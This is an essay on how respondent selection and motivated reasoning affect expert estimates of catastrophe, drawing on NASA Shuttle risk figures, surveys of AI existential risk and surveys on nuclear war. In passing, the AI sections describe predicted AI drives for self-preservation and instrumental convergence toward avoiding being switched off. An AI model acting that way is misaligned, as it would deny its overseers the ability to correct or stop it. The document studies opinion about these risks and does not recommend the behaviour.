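# Who is asked and what they want to be true: respondent selection and motivated reasoning in expert estimates of catastrophic risk

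## What is an expert estimate of catastrophic risk, and who can be asked for one?

An expert estimate of catastrophic risk is a number that a knowledgeable person gives for the chance of a disaster, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Common disasters don't require such estimates. An insurer, for example, can divide the number of house fires by the number of houses. When a catastrophe has never happened, there is nothing to count, so governments and researchers ask people, and the answer depends a good deal on whom they ask. In an unusually clear case from the 1980s, engineers and managers at NASA, the American space agency, gave estimates for the same event that differed by a factor of a thousand. The event later happened twice, so we can check their estimates.

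### The Space Shuttle estimates

In January 1986, NASA's Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident (the Rogers Commission) and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the high figures and management the low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

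The programme ended after 135 missions and two fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. The second was Columbia, which broke apart on re-entry in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is about one in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

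So the engineers were far closer, though probably still too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the risk of past flights with thirty years of hindsight and found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped after each accident, by almost a factor of ten in all. A press report reposted on the spaceflight site collectSPACE gives figures from a similar NASA safety study: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. These odds also come from a model, and if they are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did.

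IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced the history of NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA had to estimate the risk because the Shuttle was due to carry a space probe with a plutonium power source. The first contractor noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at a rate between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract judged that the Shuttle's boosters would be better and told the contractor to assume 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A second contractor, working for the Air Force, reanalysed the same record, arrived at about 1 in 100, and complained that the first study had set the data aside. NASA's own 1985 analysis then gave 1 in 100,000 for a fracture of the booster casing or its joints, much like the failure that destroyed Challenger. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, defended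 that order of magnitude before a committee of Congress, but he presented a target as an estimate, adding, "that is our design objective".

NASA did have a reason to distrust such calculations, because a pessimistic estimate from outside can also be badly wrong. During the Apollo programme, a contractor had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely below 5%. The agency's head feared the number could do harm if it became public, so he ended the study. Apollo went on to land six crews and bring them all home.

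Feynman also collected four estimates for a single component, the main engines. I calculated the last column of the table by treating each figure as the chance that an engine destroys the Shuttle on a given flight and ignoring later redesigns.

| Who gave the estimate | Engine failure, per mission | Chance of 135 flights with no such loss, if the estimate were right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |
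| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

The estimates fall as the respondent's stake in the programme rises, which looks like evidence of bias. But a respondent with nothing to gain can still be wrong. Neither accident began in a main engine, so the independent engineer's estimate fits the record worst of the four. The record is too short to choose among the other three.

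### Why a clean record settles so little

NASA managers often argued from past success. The Shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger was lost. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favoured management's estimate by a factor of only 1.3, while the loss of Challenger favoured the engineers' by a factor of 1,000. When a risk is small, nearly all the information comes from failures, or from near-failures such as the eroded booster seals that Feynman thought officials should have taken as warnings.

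Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from how often it has happened, because every surviving observer looks back on a past without it, however high the risk was. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of probability. A frequentist probability is a rate calculated from repeated past events, while a subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event. People can give a subjective probability for an unprecedented catastrophe because it does not require a past record.

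Subjective probabilities are still constrained, however. Granger Morgan, an engineering professor who has run many expert elicitations on climate and energy questions, stresses in his slides, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that they must obey the laws of probability. They should also approach the observed frequency once there is a large amount of evidence on identical repeated events. Two people who start far apart end up close together when they have plenty of evidence, but stay near their prior opinions when they have very little. Beard and colleagues note that these priors matter disproportionately for existential risks. The choice of respondents therefore largely determines which priors the estimates reflect.

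Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on such risks. In 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, the number was based at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

It is also hard to check how well the experts estimate these risks. In other fields, researchers can ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who score better. There are no past human extinctions to base such questions on. Researchers can test respondents on nearer, more ordinary events, but there is no obvious way to tell how far success on those carries over to catastrophic risk.

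### How an elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining subjective probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Morgan illustrates it with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. The interviewer first asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute drive when he missed his flight, and raises his maximum to 65. The interviewer questions the minimum in the same way, then asks for the probability that the drive takes less than 60 minutes, or more than 40, and builds a curve from the answers. The interviewer asks for the best guess last because people who give one early tend to stay too close to it. In real elicitations, Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature, has no reputation at stake yet, and can point out when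 an answer conflicts with a group's published results.

Experts are asked for numbers because a word like "likely" can mean very different probabilities to different people. When Morgan asked members of a scientific advisory committee to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probability "likely" stood for, their minimum values spanned four orders of magnitude.

Most published numbers on AI risk come from a much less thorough procedure, in which a surveyor averages the answers to a questionnaire. A pollster also wants a representative sample, whereas Morgan picks people who between them hold all the major views in the field, because he wants the range of responsible opinion. An average over such a panel tells readers little about how common each view is, so they would be wrong to read it as a poll.

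He also warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it, and he thinks this becomes more likely the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. The warning applies to most catastrophes. Nuclear war depends almost entirely on human behavior, and the course of AI depends on it at least in part.

### Who can be asked

A specialist works on the risk or on the technology that may cause it. The engineers at Marshall were specialists on the Shuttle's engines. An advocate is publicly or professionally committed to the view that the risk is high, or to the view that it is low. NASA's managers, who had to defend the Shuttle to Congress, were committed to the view that its risk was low. An outsider is neither a specialist nor an advocate, like most members of the public who answer an opinion poll.

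Superforecasters are people chosen for an excellent record in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which had more than 2,000 people forecast world events and scored them by how close their probabilities came to what happened. Some did well on every kind of question and beat subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. Beard and colleagues add that their success fell markedly on questions more than 12 months ahead, and it is unclear whether that is a limit of the forecasters or of long-range forecasting in general. The distinction between groups matters in practice because Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found specialists more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI.

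These labels overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI catastrophe by well-known people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI cannot be controlled, is listed at 99.9%. Yoshua Bengio is listed at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%; both have campaigned for more caution. Yann LeCun, who has publicly dismissed such fears for years, is listed at below 0.01%. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun are all both specialists and advocates, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. Yet Hinton's estimate is at least 1,000 times LeCun's, a gap at least as large as the one between NASA's engineers and its managers. The list is second-hand and its entries do not all refer to the same outcome, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. It does show that asking specialists neither excludes advocates nor favours only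 one side.

Calling someone an advocate does not imply that they are biased. A scientist who concludes from the evidence that a risk is high has good reason to say so publicly, and in that case the estimate came before the advocacy.

### Why two groups may differ

Two groups may give different numbers because they know different things. The Marshall engineers had seen the cracked turbine blades. A manager who had read only summaries could sincerely give a wrong estimate. Feynman allowed for this when he wrote of an "almost incredible lack of communication" between managers and engineers.

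They may also differ because of how people came to be in them. Someone who already fears a technology is more likely to take up work on its dangers, and someone who thinks the danger absurd may throw the questionnaire away. A selection effect is a difference between the people who answer and the population of interest that arises from how they came to be asked or to answer. It can enter through the sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor draws those invited. It can enter later as non-response bias, the error that arises when people who decline hold different views from those who answer. Nobody in the group need reason badly for this to happen. (How large such effects can be is a matter of arithmetic, which a later section works through.)

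The remaining possibility is that they want different things to be true. Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion one wants affect how one weighs the evidence, usually without intending to deceive. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, told IEEE Spectrum that under threat of cancellation some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality". Feynman also considered a more deliberate motive, that management wanted to assure the government of success to keep the funds coming. Sincere ignorance, motivated reasoning and deliberate reassurance would all have produced the same estimate of 1 in 100,000, so one cannot tell from a number alone which of them was behind it.

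Before looking for such causes, one has to check that the estimates answer the same question. Even the Shuttle's failure rate depends on how the question is worded. It is 1 in 68 for whole flights but 1 in 135 for launches alone, because Columbia was lost on its return. Several of the studies made for the plutonium question covered only the launch phase.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked beforehand for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment, gave a median answer of about 50%. AI researchers had given 5% to a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap. But the organisers also asked more than two years later, added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, and offered ranges to tick,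 whereas the researchers had typed a number. We therefore can't tell from these two figures how much of the gap is due to who was asked.

### Median and mean

Suppose five people give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, and the mean is 19.6%. The fifth answer accounts for 18 of those 19.6 percentage points. If that person had declined to answer, the mean would have been 2.0% and the median 1.5%. A change at the low end barely affects the mean, which would still round to 19.6% if the first person had said 0.001%, a hundred times less.

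The same thing happens in real surveys. The 2023 figure of 5% for AI researchers was the median of 1,321 answers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean of the same answers as 16.2%. A writer can accurately quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them.

Surveyors usually report the median, which is sensible if the aim is to describe a typical respondent. But there is also a respectable case for the mean. A reader who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to be right, and has no other information, should put the chance of the catastrophe at the mean, 19.6%, because even a one-in-five chance that the pessimist is right is alarming. The weak point is the assumption that all five are equally likely to be right, which gives a fifth of the weight to anyone who happens to respond.

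A compromise is to average the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 differ by less than one percentage point, but their log-odds are −4.6 and −11.5, so differences among small probabilities affect the average as much as differences among large ones. Averaging the five answers this way gives 3.8%.

Morgan generally prefers showing the spread of experts' estimates to combining them, because when experts reason from different theories, the average may represent none of their views. In the example, nobody's estimate is near 20%.

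## How much do estimates of AI risk vary with the group that is asked?

Estimates of AI risk have differed by a factor of four between groups that answered the same question in the same survey, and by as much as a factor of ten between surveys that worded the question differently. The factor of four comes from a 2012–13 questionnaire on existential catastrophe, meaning a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Members of a Greek professional association gave it an average probability of 6%, and people who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave it 24%. The factor of ten is the gap already described between the Harvard audience (about 50%) and the AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in 2023 (5%). The cause of that larger gap is unclear, so this section starts with the older survey.

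### Four groups and one questionnaire

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted grand claims about AI. The second group consisted of people who had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The third group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

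Müller and Bostrom asked all respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, the AGI group assigned 24% to the worst outcome, the philosophy group 18%, the most-cited authors 8% and the Greek association 6%. The last two groups gave only 29 and 26 answers, too few for the difference between 8% and 6% to be meaningful.

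The groups disagreed much less about timing. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines was 2040 in the AGI group and between 2048 and 2050 in the others. But the AGI group put the chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years after that at 90%, while the most-cited authors put it at 50%. This difference probably explains part of the gap in the risk estimates, since people who expect AI to go far beyond human ability will also expect it to have larger effects. The AGI group also gave the best outcome a higher probability than the most-cited authors did (28% against 20%), so its members were not simply pessimists.

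Müller and Bostrom call the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical". But they note that the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work, so a lack of technical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

The overall average depended heavily on who replied. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, because 65% of them responded and only 10% of the Greek association did. Both conference groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised and knew who was asking. The published average for existential catastrophe across all respondents is 18%. If each group counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the average would be about 12%. (Müller and Bostrom also followed up some of those who hadn't answered, a check that belongs with the methods for testing whether respondents are typical.)

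The survey's summary states that experts see about a one-in-three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. That figure matches the conference groups, whose estimates were 35% and 36%, but the estimates from the Greek association and the most-cited authors were nearer one in five.

Even experts in the same field disagreed about AI risk long before the current debate. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll, published by the AI pioneer Donald Michie in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

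### The dispute over who counts as an expert

Bostrom used the survey in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, disputed it in an *MIT Technology Review* article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni objected that Bostrom relied on groups such as the Thessaloniki conference and the Greek association. He instead surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied, a response rate of 41% compared with 31% for Müller and Bostrom.

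Etzioni asked the fellows when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom's book defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was worried about the risk even though he was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years".

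Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the two surveys hardly conflict even on timing. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 as their median date for machines that could do most jobs, and only even odds that far more capable machines would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would also have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

Etzioni had a better sample for finding out what established AI researchers believed, but he mistakenly drew a conclusion about risk from a question about dates. Müller and Bostrom asked about risk, but their only respondents comparable to the AAAI fellows were those 29 most-cited authors. Their average answer of 8% is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's headline. It is weak evidence about the typical member of the group, though, because three people answering close to 80% and 26 answering zero would have produced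 the same average.

The two sides also disagreed about who counts as an expert. Etzioni's criterion was achievement in AI research, which is a sensible qualification for judging how fast the technology will advance. But whether superintelligent machines would be safe also depends on things like what goals they would have and how governments and companies would behave, which a distinguished AI researcher may not have studied. The people who have studied these questions most closely, however, usually did so because they were already worried.

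### People who work on AI safety

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports a median of 30% for the probability that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the probability of the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research.

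The 30% is six times the AI researchers' 5%, but Bensinger's question is broader and would include a future in which humanity survives and keeps some control but loses most of what it might have achieved. Differences in wording also produced a 10-percentage-point gap between two of his questions, which the same people answered on the same day. Wording could therefore explain a fair part of the difference from the AI researchers, although it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

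In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett approached 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. In the main question, they asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. No scenario stood out as the most likely. People who agree that the danger is serious may therefore have quite different dangers in mind, so similar estimates from them support each other less than they seem to.

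A later survey recruited AI safety leaders at a summit on existential security, which narrowed the pool of respondents further. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to make a career of AI safety. Someone who worries mainly about the harms AI does today is more likely to be called an AI ethicist, and would probably not attend a summit on existential security. The respondents were therefore people who chose the field, rose in it and accepted the invitation. Their answers show what the field's leaders think, and they presumably know the arguments for concern better than anyone. But low estimates are missing partly because the people who hold them do other work.

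### Does knowing more about AI safety go with more concern?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field belonged. He asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements before giving them a short passage to read. These results are degrees of agreement, so they cannot be compared with the probabilities above.

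Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority.

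The clusters are looser than these descriptions suggest. Field linked two beliefs whenever the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people held a mixture of views. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks the risk is 2% can be concerned about it and still think that people who put it at 50% are overstating it.

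Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. The size of this gap may be imprecise, because only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements. Every average that Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7).

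He also asked how familiar respondents were with certain ideas. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous relies on it, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%, which is incompatible with the detailed results, where 37% knew at least a little about it.

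The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety concepts. Field infers that a lack of exposure shapes how researchers assess the risk, and he recommends that advocates begin by explaining the concepts. He may be right, but the same correlation would appear if worried researchers then read about safety, or if people picked up both the concern and the vocabulary from colleagues in a safety fellowship. A sceptic could also use Field's data to argue that unfamiliarity with practical machine learning makes people more concerned, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with it.

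*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by contrast, reports no significant relation between how much the audience at the Harvard event had read or heard about the subject and how high they put the risk before the talk. Newcomers and self-described experts started from similar estimates. Who chose to attend may explain why Field's correlation did not appear. The talk was based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who knew the arguments and found them silly had little reason to come.

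### An audience and three populations

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares ran the survey. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, moderated the event, and Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. The median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range.

Kestin and Soares think the gap between this and the AI researchers' 5% probably reflects the differences in who answered, when, and in what format, but they don't estimate how much each contributed. The ranges may have mattered more than they seem to, because only two of the seven options lay below 20%. The lowest was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", which might deter someone who thought the risk was 3% and not negligible from choosing it.

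Another question on the form allows a cleaner comparison because pollsters had already put the same wording to other groups. It asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, in the words of a public statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 70% of 1,001 American voters in 2023 and 93% of the audience before the talk. The audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject at the same university, agreed more than twice as often as the undergraduates. They also answered later, after two more years of progress in AI, but a change of opinion over time can't explain why the undergraduates agreed less often than voters had a year earlier.

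The event also showed that a group's estimate can change a lot even when its members stay the same. After about an hour of talk, conversation and questions, the median answer of the same 89 people was in the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Some of the newcomers may have learned something, and some may have felt awkward disagreeing with a speaker they had just heard. Either way, a survey taken only after the event would have recorded a more alarmed public than one taken only before it.

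### Who answered the surveys of late 2026?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The survey was almost certainly the one that Cybernews, an online publication, ran from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, 103 people took part. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, but preprints counted, and these don't require peer review. About 44% of the participants were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America.

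"More than half" refers to 54.9%, the sum of the 39.2% who wanted to slow development and the 15.7% who wanted to suspend it temporarily. Even if Cybernews had drawn names at random from all AI researchers, chance could move that figure by ten percentage points either way with only about 100 answers. Playtech reports who qualified but not how many people Cybernews invited, so non-response could have shifted the figure even more.

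The respondents were less gloomy than the headline implies. Playtech reports that 48.5% expected the long-term effect of AI on humanity to be good and 29.1% expected it to be bad. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing goals that their designers had not intended. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Many of them may well have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease in which AI played a part. Bensinger asked respondents about a narrower cause, AI that fails to do what its deployers want.

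These polls do not establish a trend in support for caution, because their questions and samples differ. Tech Brew (2025) reported on an earlier survey of AI researchers in which about four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. That 40% is not comparable with the 55% found eighteen months later, since a person can oppose maximum speed and still be happy with the current pace, which was a separate option in the Cybernews survey.

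Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey in which the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI causes humanity's downfall before 2050. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. Colleagues who discuss a subject with each other do not give independent estimates, and the maximum might have been lower if the newspaper had asked a different mathematics department. Other respondents considered the risk low. A third group said that too little is known to make any estimate, and an average of the numbers would leave out their view.

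### The results side by side

The table gives the result from each survey that comes closest to an estimate of risk, with the questions shortened.

| Year | Survey | Sampling frame | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | AGI conferences | 72 | If machines can one day do most jobs, how likely is an existential catastrophe in the long run? | Mean 24% |
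| 2012–13 | Same | Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | Same | Mean 18% |
| 2012–13 | Same | 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | Same | Mean 8% |
| 2012–13 | Same | Greek AI association | 26 | Same | Mean 6% |
| 2016 | Etzioni | AAAI fellows | 80 | When will we achieve superintelligence? | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| 2021 | Bensinger | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | How likely is a drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended? | Median 30% |
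| 2023 | AI Impacts | AI researchers | 1,321 | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 2025 | Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | Are catastrophic risks from advanced AI generally overstated? | 43% agree |
| March 2026 | Harvard event | People attending a talk on AI extinction | 89 | As in 2023, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% range |
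| October 2026 | Cybernews | Authors of AI papers and preprints | 103 | How likely is an AI catastrophe this century? | Over 40% say 10% or more |
| November 2026 | Svenska Dagbladet | Nordic researchers and experts | 50 | How likely is AI to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050? | From low to 60–80%; some decline to estimate |

Only Müller and Bostrom's four groups answered the same question at the same time. Their figures are means and assume that highly capable machines will exist, an assumption absent from the 2023 question. The 2023 researchers' mean of 16.2% is close to the philosophy group's 18%, while their median of 5% is closer to the Greek association's figure. To separate the effect of the group from that of the wording, a surveyor has to ask several groups the same question at once, as Karger and colleagues later did with specialists and superforecasters.

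Even in a perfectly matched comparison, the size of the gap between two groups' estimates would not show which group is mistaken. Suppose safety researchers say 30% and other AI researchers say 5% to exactly the same question. The safety researchers may be higher because they have studied arguments that most of their colleagues have never met, as Field suspects, or because people who found those arguments unconvincing went into other work. The 5% figure is also ambiguous. Kestin and Soares note that understanding the technical difficulties could raise AI researchers' estimates, but that people who choose to build AI may be inclined to think its problems solvable.

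Waiting would not help much either, because reaching the end of the century without a catastrophe would favour the 5% estimate over the 30% one by a factor of only about 1.4.

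## Does the choice of respondents matter for other catastrophes?

The choice of respondents also matters for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but people who know less about a danger do not always give lower estimates. In a 2024 survey on nuclear war, specialists gave a median probability of 5%, superforecasters gave 1% and members of the public gave 10%. All three groups answered the same question, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps, though they might in most comparisons between AI surveys. Two older surveys, on nuclear attack and bird flu, covered periods that have since ended, so we can compare their estimates with what happened.

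### Nuclear war by 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. They ran the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises and studies forecasting, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk.

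They emailed 514 specialists, whom they found through staff pages, author lists and recommendations, and professional organisations advertised the survey to others. To avoid recruiting a single school of thought, they asked recommenders for two people who would largely agree with the recommender about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. The main questionnaire was completed by 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters. The 401 members of the public had taken part in the institute's earlier studies, which recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and similar topics, so they were not a cross-section of the population.

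The groups' answers overlapped a great deal. The middle half of estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5% among specialists, 0.15% to 2.3% among superforecasters, and 1% to 35% among the public. At least a quarter of people in both the specialist and public groups gave an estimate no higher than the typical superforecaster's.

Carelessness or ignorance of expert opinion doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' lower estimates. The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the study's two questionnaires, against 7.5 for the median specialist. When Williams and colleagues asked everyone to predict the specialists' median estimate, the superforecasters did better than the specialists themselves, so most of them probably knew that their own estimates were lower than the specialists'. The third of specialists whose predictions were least accurate gave a median of 25% for the catastrophe, so some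 of the most worried specialists may not have realised how unusual their views were.

Nor did the two groups clearly differ in doctrine. Respondents chose between opposing statements on four disputed issues, such as whether nuclear deterrence is inherently fragile, and Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between specialists and superforecasters. (With only 41 superforecasters, they could have missed a moderate one.) The groups differed much more in the probabilities they gave to particular events before 2030:

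| Event before 2030 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% |
| A country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A country deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.5% |
| A terrorist group or other non-state actor acquires one | 1% | 0.3% |
| A country other than Iran joins the nuclear powers | 1% | 5% |

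The specialists gave nearly the same answer to all five questions, although the events are very different, while the superforecasters' answers varied by a factor of 100. Many specialists may have typed 1% to mean "very unlikely", while the superforecasters, who have years of practice with numerical forecasts, distinguished between very unlikely events. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from how people use small numbers rather than from disagreement about nuclear weapons.

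On the last question, the superforecasters gave the higher estimate. They also put the chance of Iran acquiring nuclear weapons slightly higher than the specialists did, at 30% against 25%, so their estimates were not lower for every danger. This may be because they relied more on how often things have happened before. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, whereas several countries have built one.

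The specialists' 5% also depends on which specialists took part. Those affiliated with governments tended to give lower estimates and those in advocacy organisations higher ones, but there were so few of them that the differences could be due to chance. Most respondents came from universities and think tanks, and few had worked in government. The questionnaire was available only in English, and very few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, even though Russia, China and North Korea all have nuclear weapons.

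The public's answers depend heavily on the question. Williams and colleagues cite a February 2024 poll in which 67% of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely. A similar poll two years earlier, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, found 34%. "Fairly likely" is vague, and respondents may have had a single small weapon in mind, in which case they could give a low probability to 10 million deaths without contradicting themselves.

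### A senator's list of experts

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, had surveyed specialists about nuclear attack twenty years earlier. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 people he sent a questionnaire to. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world. The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The mean for the ten-year period was 29.2%.

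No such attack took place but, as with the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, a clean record is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high. After four years without an attack, the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless joked that 2010 would have to be terrible for the five-year estimates to be valid.

Another of Lugar's questions, on how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, provides a better test. The median respondent expected four new nuclear powers within ten years. There was at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. Only eight of the 77 people who answered had predicted fewer than two, so about nine in ten overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that they also overestimated the risk of an attack, because people who expect more nuclear powers will generally expect more opportunities for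 an attack.

Lugar invited people whose opinions he valued, and he said the survey was not a scientific poll. He left out serving officials but tried to recruit from both the political left and right, and he sent questionnaires to several dozen experts abroad. Respondents' views on non-proliferation spending were still one-sided. Of 84 respondents, 66 thought their country spent too little and none thought it spent too much. When asked for the top priority, 27 of the 85 named a programme Lugar had co-founded to secure former Soviet weapons, or one of its objectives.

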